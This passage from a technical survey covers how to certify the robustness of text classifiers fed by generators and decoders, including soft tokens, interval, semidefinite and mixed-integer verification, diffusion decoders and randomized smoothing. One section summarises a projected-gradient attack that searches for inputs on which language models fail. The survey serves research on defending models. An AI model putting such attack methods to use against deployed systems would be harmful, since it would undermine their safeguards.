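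A choice among n options can carry at most log₂ n bits, but a vector of exact weights can carry far more. At high temperatures, training may lead a network to depend on this extra information, and rounding the weights to a single option then lowers performance. Maddison and colleagues observed this "integrality gap" in a network that completes the lower half of handwritten digits. As a cautious guideline, they suggest temperatures of at most 1/(n − 1), below which the distribution has no peak at a mixture of options. For a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, that limit would be about 0.00003.

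Both groups evaluated their trained networks with discrete choices. On a digit-completion task with ten-way choices, Jang and colleagues report a test loss of 59.0 for Gumbel-softmax and 73.1 for a standard method that estimates gradients from discrete samples. Maddison and colleagues compared their relaxation with a stronger method and found that it generally did better for non-linear networks and worse for linear ones. The relaxation can therefore train discrete networks well, even though, as Maddison and colleagues point out, its gradients are unbiased for the relaxed network but biased for the discrete one. Training can tolerate this bias, but a proof has no comparable tolerance for error, so a certificate that is correct for the relaxed network may not hold for the discrete one.

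### Discrete forward, soft backward

Jang and colleagues also describe a "straight-through" variant for cases that need a definite choice. In the forward pass, which computes the output, the program takes the argmax of y and passes on a single token. In the backward pass, which computes gradients, it uses the derivatives of the soft vector. The two passes no longer match, and the loss in the digit-completion task was slightly higher, at 59.7. Shen recommends the variant for text because the decoder then continues from an exact token.

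The straight-through estimator does not help a verifier. It gives the classifier the embedding of a real token, as the transfer condition requires, but a verifier analyses the forward pass, where the embedding again jumps whenever the chosen token changes. The soft derivatives are used only in training.

The soft and hard variants are easy to confuse in code. *A Semi-Supervised Text Generation Framework Combining a Deep Transformer and a GAN* (Wang, 2025) mentions that a single option of PyTorch's Gumbel-softmax function switches between them. Anyone relying on a certificate for a soft decoder should check that the deployed program doesn't use the hard setting.

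### What a discriminator can detect

Soft tokens have been popular in generative adversarial networks (GANs) for text. A GAN trains a generator to produce samples and a discriminator to tell them from real data. The generator improves by following gradients through the discriminator. With text, the argmax blocks these gradients, so some designs pass the generator's probabilities to the discriminator instead of the chosen tokens. Each word of a real sentence enters as a one-hot vector, with a one for that word and zeros for all others.

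Replacing emitted tokens with weighted averages makes the discriminator's task too easy. Haidar, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Code and Text-based Generative Adversarial Networks for Soft-text Generation*, illustrate the problem with a two-word language. The real words are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the generator's outputs lie on the line segment between them. The discriminator can separate real from generated text just by checking whether its input is at an end of the segment, without knowing which sentences make sense. Shen makes the same objection, that a discriminator can reject everything that isn't one-hot.

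Haidar and colleagues therefore made the real text soft too. They trained an autoencoder on real sentences and gave the autoencoder's soft reconstructions to the discriminator. In the two-word picture, this replaces the two end points with two short pieces of the same segment. They report better text than conventional GANs produce on image captions and SNLI sentences.

For certification, this means that a network can respond very differently to a soft token and to the nearest real token. The evidence is indirect because it comes from discriminators, which are trained to tell soft text from real text and receive the weights themselves. A sentiment classifier isn't trained to make that distinction, and it receives only an averaged embedding, which loses much of the detail. Still, ordinary training uses only the embeddings of real tokens, so it doesn't make the classifier behave sensibly on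 averages. Haidar and colleagues' remedy suggests adding soft text to the classifier's training data. That might bring the margins at soft and real tokens closer together, but it would not prove that they are close.

### Searching with soft tokens

Researchers also use soft tokens to search for inputs on which a language model fails. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) gave each position of an input weights over the vocabulary and adjusted them using gradients. The possible weights at one position form a simplex, whose corners are the single tokens.

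An input deep inside the simplex may work well during the search but fail after rounding. To limit this error, Geisler and colleagues restricted the entropy of the weights, a measure of how widely they are spread. In one example, this and the method's other steps reduced the options at each position from about 65,000 to about ten. After every search step, the program rounded the weights to actual tokens, ran the model again on the rounded text, and kept the best text so far.

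The entropy control seems to have helped only a little. It lowered the average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, with standard errors of about 0.01 on both, and Geisler and colleagues attribute most of their improvement over an earlier Gumbel-softmax method to the choice of relaxation. They also observe that effective discrete inputs appear much harder to find than effective relaxed ones. Many failures in the relaxed space may therefore not correspond to any failure on real text, but a verifier working in that space would still have to rule them all out.

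### Soft tokens around financial sentences

In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) used soft tokens to analyse when a rewording that preserves meaning according to one model can flip the label given by another. The classifier, FinBERT, labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. A second model, Sentence-BERT, turned each sentence into a single vector, and the distance between two vectors measured how much the meaning had changed.

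They drew 200 sentences whose labels all human annotators had agreed on and kept the 190 that FinBERT labelled correctly. Both models use the same vocabulary of 30,522 word pieces, so the same weights at each position could be used to average each model's own embeddings. At the start, the original token had a score of 20 and every other token 0, which gives the original a weight of 0.99994. They then varied the scores along 32 random directions, with a new set for each sentence. They added no Gumbel noise because they needed derivatives rather than samples.

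Let u be the 32 coordinates of such a change. For small changes, the squared distance in Sentence-BERT's space is about uᵀBu, and FinBERT's internal vector moves by about Ju, where the matrices B and J come from the derivatives of the two models. Let w be the direction, scaled to length one, in which FinBERT's internal vector must move to change the gap between the correct label and its closest rival, and let γ be the distance to the point where the label flips. If the change in meaning may be at most η, the largest movement along w in this linear approximation is

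η√Σ, with Σ = wᵀ J B⁻¹ Jᵀ w,

and the label can flip if this exceeds γ. The real models are not linear. Let r(η) be the largest error of the linear prediction over all u with uᵀBu ≤ η². Then no flip is possible for any of these u if

η√Σ < γ − r(η).

This can serve as a certificate only for soft tokens, and only with a proven bound on r(η). Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that r(η) shrinks in proportion to η² when the second derivatives are bounded. For FinBERT, they measured the error in only one direction per sentence, the one the linear model predicts to be worst, and did not compute a bound.

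On average, the actual movement followed the linear prediction up to η of about 0.03. Beyond that it was smaller than predicted, because a soft token cannot leave the convex hull of the embeddings, while the linear prediction keeps growing. None of the real paraphrases generated for comparison was closer to its original sentence than about 0.25, so the approximation was accurate only for changes roughly eight times smaller than the closest paraphrase.

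This measurement also starts far from text. The softmax hardly responds to small changes in the scores when nearly all the weight is on one token, so Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari lowered the original token's score from 20 to 10 for this test. This reduces the token's weight to 0.42 and spreads the other 0.58 evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, so more than half of each soft token is an average of all the other word pieces.

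Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's best evidence that the method predicts real failures comes from a second model, which they built from the generated paraphrases instead of soft tokens. Given a random sentence with a label-flipping paraphrase and a random one without, this model's ratio γ/√Σ ranked the two correctly about 91% of the time. But the linear approximation counted up to 97% of the sentences as vulnerable, while trying all the retained paraphrases, typically 35 per sentence, flipped only 39%. Some of this gap is due to the small number of paraphrases. They recommend the ratio for ranking sentences by risk, not for predicting the exact change that flips a label. They did not compare the soft-token predictions with real flips.

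### From useful gradients to a proof

Soft tokens are adequate for training and search if their gradients point in a useful direction often enough. Errors slow the process or reduce performance, but they do not lead to false conclusions, because someone evaluates the discrete network or the rounded text at the end. A certificate has to hold for every z in the latent region, and nobody will ever decode most of those points, so a final evaluation cannot make up for errors in the certificate.

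To cover the emitted text, the guarantee would also need two things. First, the verifier must bound the margin over the whole region, because derivatives at a point and measurements in a few directions don't bound it elsewhere. Second, a proof must connect soft tokens to emitted ones. It could establish the transfer condition for the certified region or, if the margin is at least c on all soft sequences, show that replacing each soft sequence with the emitted text lowers the margin by less than c. The bound (1 − p_w)·D can help show the latter, but only if the decoder is confident throughout the region. It isn't if the region contains a point where the emitted token switches, because the two tokens tie there.

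An emitted text stops at the end marker, but in a soft sequence the end marker has some weight at every position, so the length needs separate treatment. One can fix the number of positions in advance or relax the length as well, as Geisler and colleagues did by giving each token a degree of presence between 0 and 1. Either choice adds another difference between the certified object and the emitted text.

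Feeding tokens back into the decoder causes the most trouble. The guarantee that the largest weight falls on the right token applies to a single position, with its scores already given. If the decoder reads a soft token at position four, such as a mixture of "best" and "worst", its scores at position five depend on that mixture, and the highest may belong to a word that would follow neither. From there on, even rounding the soft sequence may not give the text that the real decoder emits. Feeding back the emitted token instead keeps the later scores exact but brings back the jumps that averaging removed. Decoders that choose all positions in parallel avoid this problem because they don't feed chosen tokens back.

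## Decoders with continuous latents or parallel output

Rounding and feedback both come from the usual design of a text decoder, so a different decoder might avoid them. Certification would then be easier, as it is for image generators. An image decoder outputs pixel values and an image classifier takes pixel values as input, so a verifier can treat the two as one continuous network. Saving the image rounds each pixel, typically to one of 256 brightness levels, but this moves a pixel by at most half a level. Slightly wider intervals cover that change, while covering the jump between two tokens would require much wider ones.

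### Proofs through an image generator

For images, the transfer condition holds by construction, because the verifier pushes the latent region Z through the decoder and uses a set that encloses the result as R. The shape of R can make certification difficult. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) encoded a photo of a face and its mirror image, then decoded the points on the line between the two latent vectors, which produced pictures of a head turning from one side to the other. In pixel space these pictures form a winding curve, and its convex hull also contains the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end pictures, which is not a sensible face. A verifier that works with convex sets has to prove the label for that average too.

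GenProve, originally named ApproxLine, follows the curve instead (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*). An affine layer turns a line segment into another line segment. A ReLU layer bends the segment wherever a coordinate crosses zero, so the verifier cuts it there and continues with the pieces. Cutting alone would give the exact set of outputs, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. GenProve therefore encloses groups of short neighbouring pieces in boxes, applies the interval rules to the boxes, and keeps the longer pieces exact.

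If the margin is positive on every remaining piece and box, the label is correct on the whole latent segment, which is the deterministic guarantee. When this guarantee fails, GenProve can still bound the share of the segment on which the label is correct, because each piece carries a weight equal to its share of the original segment. In a small example from Mirman and colleagues, the decoder turns the segment into a chain of four pieces with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The classifier's ReLU layer cuts two of them in half, making six. The verifier puts a box around the first five, whose weights total 0.6. At the output, the label is correct on the whole box but on only part of the sixth piece, so it is correct for at least 60% of the segment. Cutting the sixth piece where the two scores tie would give the exact share.

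The full-size test used a decoder for celebrity photos joined to a detector for 40 attributes such as "bald" or "young". Together, the two networks have nearly 100,000 units. Across 100 pairs of photos with matching attributes, the upper and lower bounds on the share differed by less than 0.002 on average, and the computation took under 30 seconds. The exact method often ran out of memory, and random sampling, which would have given only 99.99% confidence, often ran out of time. Two precise convex methods were unable to prove anything on a version for handwritten digits.

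For the turning head, Mirman and colleagues proved that 32 of the 40 detector outputs stay correct along the entire segment. When they moved a hidden vector in the direction that adds a moustache, 30 outputs were provably stable. The output for "no beard" was stable on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment. These bounds are very precise, but they give no protection against an attacker who can choose a hidden vector from the other 16.5%.

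A segment has one dimension, while a box around a hidden vector has as many as the latent space. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, verified such boxes for the decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE), the type of model that Bowman and colleagues trained on sentences. They describe a ReLU with input x and output y by three conditions:

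y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y(y − x) ≤ 0.

The first two conditions make both factors in the third non-negative, so their product must be zero and y equals either 0 or x. A semidefinite program is an optimization problem that can relax such quadratic conditions while tracking products of pairs of units. It therefore retains some of the information about how units vary together, which IBP loses. Every intermediate result of the solver gives a valid bound, so the solver can be stopped early.

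The decoder had about 10,000 units and generated MNIST digits. For each of 100 digits, Dathathri and colleagues tried to prove that the decoded image stays within a fixed distance of the original, which they set to the median distance between a digit and the nearest image with a different label. Using IBP, they proved this for half of the digits when each latent coordinate could move by about 0.01 standard deviations. The semidefinite method gave the same share at about 0.5 standard deviations. Part of the difference arises because IBP bounds the distance pixel by pixel.

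This test did not include a classifier, so a proof about labels would also have to carry the bounds through a second network. The test is still relevant to text because nobody had trained the decoder to be easy to verify. Certified training can tighten a classifier's bounds, but Dathathri and colleagues point out that when a generator defines the set of inputs, the verifier has to use the generator as it is. Their bounds also loosen as networks grow. For image classifiers of 10,000 to 20,000 units, one proof took up to three hours on a GPU.

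Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, verified a generator and a classifier together. Their generator takes an image x and a latent vector z and outputs x under changed conditions, such as fog or a different brightness. The region contains every z of length at most δ, measured relative to the generator's spread for that image. Most verifiers are designed for piecewise-linear networks, such as those with ReLUs, but these generators end in a sigmoid for every pixel value, which means 784 sigmoids for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 colour image.

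Wu and colleagues enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines and attempt a proof. If it fails, the solver returns a counterexample, which may exist only because the enclosure is too wide. In that case they add a two-piece linear bound that excludes this point and try again. For one pair of MNIST networks, with shear as the perturbation, this refinement raised the average certified δ from 0.139 to 0.157 and the average time for the largest proof from 8 to 84 seconds. A single pass of bounds without search reached 0.104.

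How much they could prove depends heavily on the kind of change. They started with 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly, and the table gives the number for which they proved that the label stays the same over the whole region.

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
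| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

An image without a proof may have a real counterexample, or the solver may not have finished. The generator may also have caused a real counterexample by outputting an image that no longer shows the original digit. Wu and colleagues accept that the generator's quality limits the guarantee, but see an advantage in getting an image that a person can inspect.

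### Where text decoders round

The sentence VAE of Bowman and colleagues has a continuous hidden vector z, like the image models, but its decoder rounds to a token at every position and feeds that token back, as ordinary text decoders do. A powerful decoder may also learn to ignore z, a problem Shen describes. Greedy decoding would then give the same text everywhere in the region, so a certificate would be easy to obtain but would cover only a single sentence.

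Non-autoregressive decoders compute the scores for all positions at once to speed up generation. A typical translation model encodes the source sentence, predicts the length of the output, runs the decoder once on that many positions and takes the argmax at each. No position receives the token chosen at another, so the model rounds to tokens only at the end. The input is a list of source tokens, though, so there is no continuous region to certify unless the designer adds a latent vector. The predicted length is also discrete, and every position depends on it.

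Diffusion models generate data by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. For text, the noise can replace the token embeddings. *LangFlow* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a random vector at every position. At each step, a network computes token probabilities for all positions, and the soft tokens formed from these probabilities determine how the vectors move. After the last step, the network runs once more, and the argmax at each position gives the text. Chen and colleagues report that LangFlow is the first continuous diffusion model to rival discrete ones in text quality.

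LangFlow adds no new noise during generation, so the text is a fixed function of the starting vectors, and a small ball around them can serve as Z. If a diffusion model added fresh noise at each step, the verifier would have to cover those random inputs too. LangFlow passes only continuous values from step to step. In theory the process is also reversible, so one could run it backwards from a given review to find suitable starting vectors.

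*Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) gives a general description of continuous diffusion for text, in which an encoder turns a text y into vectors and a decoder turns vectors into text. The only condition is that decoding the encoded text returns y. This guarantees correct rounding only at the exact embeddings of a text, but diffusion generally ends at vectors near them. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the projection to tokens as a separate source of error and warns that small shifts in embedding space can change the meaning disproportionately.

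A fourth design rounds to tokens in stages. *Beyond Hard Masks* (2026) presents EvoToken-DLM, which starts from a prompt followed by mask tokens (placeholders) and fills them in block by block. Each position starts as a mask, then becomes a mixture of the mask's embedding and a soft token, then a pure soft token, and finally a single token. All these states lie in the convex hull of the token embeddings if the mask counts as a token. Once every position in a block is a pure soft token, the model converts them all to single tokens at once, and later blocks depend on those tokens.

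In the previous approach, soft tokens stood in for what the decoder actually read. EvoToken-DLM computes with soft tokens directly, each an average of the K most likely tokens, so within a block a verifier that covers these averages analyses the deployed model. This is no longer true once the block becomes text. The model also makes discrete choices before then. If the last of the K tokens trades places with the next candidate, the average jumps. The model must also select which positions advance at each step. Masked diffusion models usually do this by confidence, so a small shift can change the order in which positions settle.

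### Two separate gains

Parallel output removes feedback between positions. If "best" switches to "worst" at the fourth position, the scores at the fifth do not change, so a verifier can bound the scores at each position regardless of which tokens are selected elsewhere. A continuous latent provides a region Z from which to start the proof. Either feature can occur without the other, as the other designs show, but the two are easy to confuse because diffusion over embeddings has both.

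| Decoder | Region to start from | Chosen tokens fed back | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence VAE | around the hidden vector | after every position | position by position |
| Non-autoregressive translation | none, unless added | never | once, at the end |
| LangFlow | around the starting noise | never | once, at the end |
| EvoToken-DLM | none, unless added | after every block | block by block |

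All four decoders round to tokens before a text classifier reads the output, so a near-tie in LangFlow's final output can still make the classifier's input jump. The classifier could take the final vectors directly, as with images, but reading, storing or forwarding the text would still require rounding.

### The price of parallel output

A parallel decoder requires the number of output positions before it can fill them. *Beyond Hard Masks* fixes the length in advance, at 128, 256 or 512 tokens. If a translation model predicts the length instead, a verifier has to handle every length the model can predict within the region, with a separate set of positions for each.

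Diffusion also replaces one long chain of computation by another. An ordinary decoder runs its network once per token, and a diffusion model runs its network once per refinement step. In the simplest schedule for a model like LangFlow, a step computes

z′ = (1 − a) z + a ẑ(z),

where z holds the current vectors, ẑ(z) the soft tokens that the network predicts from them, and a is a number that rises to 1 by the last step. If r and r̂ are the interval radii of z and ẑ(z), IBP gives z′ the radius (1 − a) r + a r̂, as if the two could vary independently. Take a single coordinate with z between −1 and 1, let ẑ(z) = −z and a = ½. Then z′ is always 0, but IBP returns the interval from −1 to 1.

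Such losses can build up over the steps. They are bounded, because a soft token never leaves the convex hull of the embeddings, but intervals as wide as the whole vocabulary are useless for certifying a label. GenProve's line segments would not solve the problem either. Cutting a segment is exact for piecewise-linear networks, but LangFlow's network is a transformer, whose attention layers multiply units and apply softmax, which turns segments into curves. The refinement method of Wu and colleagues extends to softmax, though they tested it on generators that run only once.

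Running the network fewer times makes the proof shorter but the text worse. The main experiments in *Beyond Hard Masks* use a model with eight billion parameters. Its average accuracy on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, was 39.45% with one run per output token, 31.64% with one run per two tokens, and 17.06% with one per four. At one run per token, a 512-token text takes 512 runs, whereas the largest image networks that Mirman and colleagues verified had about 100,000 units and ran once.

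The third drawback is that tokens chosen in parallel may be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a decoder's hidden state fits "very good" and "not bad" equally well. The first position is then evenly split between "very" and "not", and the second between "good" and "bad". If the decoder samples each position independently, half of its outputs will be "very bad" or "not good". Greedy decoding has the same problem near the tie, where small shifts in the scores can select any of the four combinations. A verifier should not certify the label "positive" here, even with tighter bounds, because the decoder can emit "very bad".

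Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CoDAR*, measure how much this independence costs. Let X be the final sequence of vectors, X_i the vector at position i, Y the text and Y_i its token at position i. Write H(Y | X) for the entropy of Y given X, meaning the uncertainty about the text that remains once X is known. A decoder that picks each token from X_i alone has an expected loss that exceeds the best possible one by at least

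Σ_i H(Y_i | X_i) − H(Y | X) = [ Σ_i H(Y_i | X) − H(Y | X) ] + Σ_i [ H(Y_i | X_i) − H(Y_i | X) ].

The first bracket on the right measures how strongly the tokens still depend on each other when all of X is known. In the example, each position has one bit of uncertainty and the pair together also has one bit, so the bracket is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The other sum measures the loss from decoding one vector at a time. LangFlow avoids this loss because its final run takes all positions as input. Any decoder that picks the tokens independently still has the first loss, however much of X it can use.

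Shen, Zhao and colleagues also trained two decoders to recover the tokens of a text from its hidden vectors. A linear classifier applied to each position separately recovered 15.4% of the tokens when each vector had 64 dimensions and 29.7% when it had 768. A transformer that used the whole sequence and the tokens it had already recovered reached 84.1% and 91.5%. Because the transformer also used those earlier tokens, the comparison does not show how well a parallel decoder with access to the whole sequence would do.

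They adopted the transformer for their own model, CoDAR, which runs diffusion over embeddings and then generates the text one token at a time. CoDAR produces better text than earlier latent diffusion models. But it combines the drawbacks of both designs for verification, because a verifier must bound many refinement steps and then handle a decoder that feeds every chosen token back as input.

### Certificates for generated text

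A brief search of preprints found no certificate that runs from a latent region through a text decoder and then a classifier, though a more thorough search might find one. The certificates found in the brief search guard against other kinds of change.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) addresses attacks that alter the training data. It builds on an older defence for classifiers, which splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes a vote among the models. One altered example can affect only one model, so at worst it moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up and shrinks the lead by two. A lead of at least 2k + 1 votes therefore survives k alterations. Feedback between tokens makes generated text harder to certify. Certifying several tokens in sequence gives tight bounds but takes a long time.

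*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the noise of a text diffusion model to protect a classifier. The method randomly replaces or masks words in the input and averages the classifier's output over many such versions. If the correct label provably keeps a probability of at least one half for every text within a given distance of the original, the averaged classifier labels all of those texts correctly. This guarantee covers edits to a given text, and extending it to a decoder's output would require a proof that all of the output lies within that distance.

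The closest proposal is GCert, which certifies a classifier along directions in a generator's latent space. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) introduces the method and suggests that a different generator would extend it to text, but all of the paper's experiments are on images. GCert also requires the latent space to have a continuity property, which rounding breaks.

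## Keeping the token choice discrete

A proof about emitted text can keep the rounding step. If the verifier works with tokens throughout, its region contains only the embeddings of texts that the decoder can emit, so the transfer condition holds automatically. For sentences with a few typos, Huang and colleagues could run every variant. But a latent region has infinitely many points and may decode to more texts than anyone can list, so the verifier has to either build the token choice into the proof or use a sample of real texts.

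### Greedy decoding as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program consists of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. A solver searches for the values that maximize or minimize a chosen quantity, and if it finishes, the answer is exact. Wang and colleagues wrote a whole image-captioning model in this form, including its greedy decoding.

Each ReLU needs one yes-or-no variable δ. If the input a lies between a negative bound ℓ and a positive bound u, the output b satisfies

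b ≥ 0,  b ≥ a,  b ≤ uδ,  b ≤ a − ℓ(1 − δ).

The first and third conditions force b to be 0 when δ = 0, and the second and fourth force b to equal a when δ = 1. The bounds come from interval arithmetic.

The token choice works in a similar way. Let o_v be the score of token v, ℓ_v its lower bound, and U the largest upper bound of any token. Wang and colleagues add a variable o_max and one indicator δ_v per token:

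o_max ≥ o_v for every v,
o_max ≤ o_v + (U − ℓ_v)(1 − δ_v) for every v,
Σ_v δ_v = 1.

Exactly one indicator δ_v equals 1. For that token, the second line becomes o_max ≤ o_v, so its score must be the maximum. For every other token, the added amount U − ℓ_v is large enough that the line always holds. The decoder's next input is Σ_v δ_v E(v), the same formula as for a soft token, except that one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

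Here is one step for a decoder with a single hidden number z between 0 and 2 and three tokens (the scores are invented):

| Token | Score | Range of the score | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| best | 3 − z | 1 to 3 | (2, 1) |
| better | 1 + z | 1 to 3 | (1, 2) |
| worst | z − 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | (−2, 1) |

U is 3, so the added amounts are 2, 2 and 3.5. At z = 0.5 the scores are 2.5, 1.5 and 0, so o_max must be at least 2.5. Setting the indicator for "better" to 1 would require o_max ≤ 1.5, and setting the one for "worst" to 1 would require o_max ≤ 0, so only "best" can be chosen, and the next input is (2, 1). Above z = 1, "better" has the highest score and the next input is (1, 2). At z = 1 the program allows either token, so a proof holds however the decoder breaks the tie.

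The next input therefore has only two possible values over the whole range of z. The convex hull of the three embeddings would also contain (0, 1), halfway between "best" and "worst". The program also excludes "worst", because it accounts for the fact that "worst" scores 1.5 less than "better" for any given z. The score ranges alone cannot exclude it, since "worst" can reach 1.5 and each of the others can fall to 1.

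All this assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding errors could change the order of nearly tied tokens. Adding a small tolerance to the second line covers these cases by counting every token within that tolerance of the maximum as a possible choice.

For a longer text, the program contains one copy of the decoder per position, and the indicators at each position determine the input to the next. A classifier could be added at the end of the same program, since its input at each position is also a sum of indicators times embeddings. The solver would then minimize the classifier's margin over the latent region. A positive minimum would prove the label for every text emitted from that region, while a negative one would come with a z whose emitted text the classifier gets wrong. Wang and colleagues did not attach a classifier, but their encoding would allow it for ReLU networks. LSTM gates and attention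 multiply variables together, and linear constraints can only approximate those products.

### Proofs for a small captioner

Wang and colleagues verified the length of the output instead of a label. Their images show one to three handwritten digits on a strip of 28 by 112 pixels, and the caption lists the digits from left to right. The decoder is a recurrent ReLU network with 32 hidden units, and the full model captions 91.2% of the test images correctly. They asked whether changing every pixel by at most r, with pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, can make the caption longer than the correct one.

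At each position, the program subtracts the end marker's score from the highest score among the other tokens. The solver looks for the image in the set that makes the smallest of these differences, over a fixed number of positions, as large as possible. If this maximum is positive, the image produces a caption that is too long, but if it is negative, the end marker scores highest at one or more of those positions for every image in the set.

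A gradient attack with 10,000 steps per image and a random search with 10,000 tries both failed to lengthen any caption for r up to 0.01. These failures could mean either that the model was safe or that the attacks were weak. With a limit of 30 minutes per image, the solver proved that small changes are safe, but as r grew, it timed out and left a large share of the images undecided. At r = 0.1, an attack did lengthen a caption, from "6, 1" to "6, 1, 1".

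This model's vocabulary is about as small as a captioner's can be, and its captions for the training images are at most three digits long. A decoder with FinBERT's 30,522 word pieces and 20 positions would need 610,440 token indicators, plus one variable for each ReLU that could be on or off. Letting the indicators take fractional values makes the problem easier but allows weighted averages again. For Show-and-Tell, a larger captioner with an LSTM decoder, Wang and colleagues only ran attacks. On 500 photos, they found one caption longer than 20 words, and there is no proof of whether others exist.

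### Votes over altered texts

Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes the most common label. Every copy is a sequence of real tokens, and the verifier uses only the labels, so it needs no equations for the network and can treat a large language model as a black box. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) adapted the method from images to word substitutions.

Each word has a set of synonyms that the attacker may use and a perturbation set, usually larger, from which the smoothing draws a random replacement. Suppose the attacker changes "best" to "better", and the perturbation sets of these two words contain 100 words each, 95 of them in common. Then 95% of the randomized copies of one text are equally likely to come from the other. No label's share of the votes can therefore differ by more than five percentage points between the two texts, whatever the classifier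 does with the remaining copies.

For several words the overlaps multiply. Let q_i be the smallest overlap between the perturbation set of word i and that of any of its synonyms. The vote shares then change by at most

q = 1 − Π_i q_i.

The correct label's share can fall by q while a rival's rises by q. So if p_c is the share of label c on the original text, the correct label y wins on every allowed text when

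p_y − max { p_c : c ≠ y } > 2q.

If each of the three replaceable words in "They made the best films." has an overlap of 0.95, then q is 0.143 and the gap must exceed 0.285. The verifier estimates the shares from a sample, so it adds a safety allowance to this threshold. With 5,000 copies, two labels and a 1% risk of error, the allowance is 0.046, which raises the threshold to 0.331. A vote of 70% to 30% passes because its gap is 0.40.

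Longer texts seem hopeless at first. The gap is never larger than 1, so q must stay below one half, and fourteen replaceable words with an overlap of 0.95 already push it above that. The construction of the perturbation sets solves most of this problem. Ye and colleagues link words through chains of synonyms, and if a linked group has at most K words, the whole group becomes the perturbation set of each member. The overlap is then complete, and swapping one member for another does not affect the vote at all. A larger K makes more groups fit but also scrambles the text more. On IMDB, a convolutional network reached these percentages:

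| K | Correct on unaltered reviews | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5 | 65.6 |
| 100 | 88.1 | 81.2 |
| 1,000 | 67.5 | 65.1 |

In the same setting, the interval method of Jia and colleagues certified 79.7%, so the gain for this kind of network is small. The bigger advance was certifying BERT, for which interval methods had given no usable result. Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of the reviews with a smoothed BERT. A normally trained BERT classified 91% of unaltered reviews correctly but only 20.1% under a substitution attack. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, smoothing certified only 24.9% and intervals 14.0%.

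The guarantee applies to the vote, known as the smoothed classifier, and not to the underlying network. It therefore doesn't protect anyone who deploys plain BERT, and deploying the vote requires running BERT many times per review. The guarantee is also statistical. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) points out that such methods are not strictly sound, since they may wrongly report success, typically with a probability of 0.01%. For the text methods it surveys, that probability is higher, from 0.1% to 5%, with 5,000 to 30,050 samples.

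Smoothing could also be applied to the hidden vector z. The older version for images adds random noise to a continuous input, and its proof holds for any function, including a discontinuous one. One could therefore add noise to z, decode each noisy vector greedily, classify the resulting texts and count the votes. The certificate would cover a ball of hidden vectors, but it would guarantee only that the majority label among the texts decoded near each z stays the same. The classifier could still mislabel the text decoded from z itself.

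### Masking words instead

A defender rarely knows which synonyms an attacker will use. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, therefore hide randomly chosen words behind a placeholder. If a text has h words, k of them stay visible, and the attacker alters d, then the probability that at least one altered word is visible is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

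where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the placeholders hide all the altered words, the masked copies of the two texts are identical and receive the same label. The share of label c can therefore fall by at most βΔ, where β is the fraction of copies labelled c among those that show an altered position. For 40 words with four visible and five altered, Δ is 0.43.

Zeng and colleagues report certifying more than half of the AG News texts against any change of five words, and more than half of the SST sentences against any change of two. These changes include replacing "best" with "worst", which should change the label.

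The method depends on heavy masking. If most words stay visible, a single altered word appears in most of the copies. They could all switch to the same wrong label and outvote the rest, so the counting argument cannot certify even one change. A correct value of β does not help, because only the copies that hide the altered word are sure to keep their votes. In practice, researchers estimate β because it depends on which words the attacker chooses. *MaskPure* (2024) approximates it by the overall share of label c. With only 10% of the words masked on AG News, the paper lists a median radius of one word, which the counting argument does not support.

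*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5, which the researchers could query but not inspect. A language model first shortens the input to its most important words. The method then replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms from a dictionary and similar sources, groups the resulting texts by meaning, and counts only the votes from the largest group. With 1,000 copies per input and 95% confidence, the average certified radius was 1.58 words on SST-2 (the two-label version of SST) and 3.51 on AG News, compared with 1.24 and 2.78 for plain masking. CluCERT's average radius was 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, although changing one number in such a problem can change the correct answer. CluCERT ran about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, an earlier method in which a language model fills in the masked words.

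These radii are better read as estimates than as proven bounds. The proof requires that a masked copy reveal nothing about the masked word, but a dictionary synonym depends on the word it replaces. The proof also bounds the unfiltered vote, while Wang, Jin and colleagues apply the bound to the votes that remain after grouping. Like *MaskPure*, they estimate an unknown constant, in their case by assuming that the classifier's label is roughly independent of whether an altered word is visible. Finally, the radius counts changes in the shortened text, but changing one word in the original could lead the language model to keep different words, which could change several words in the shortened text.

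### Certificates that attacks can break

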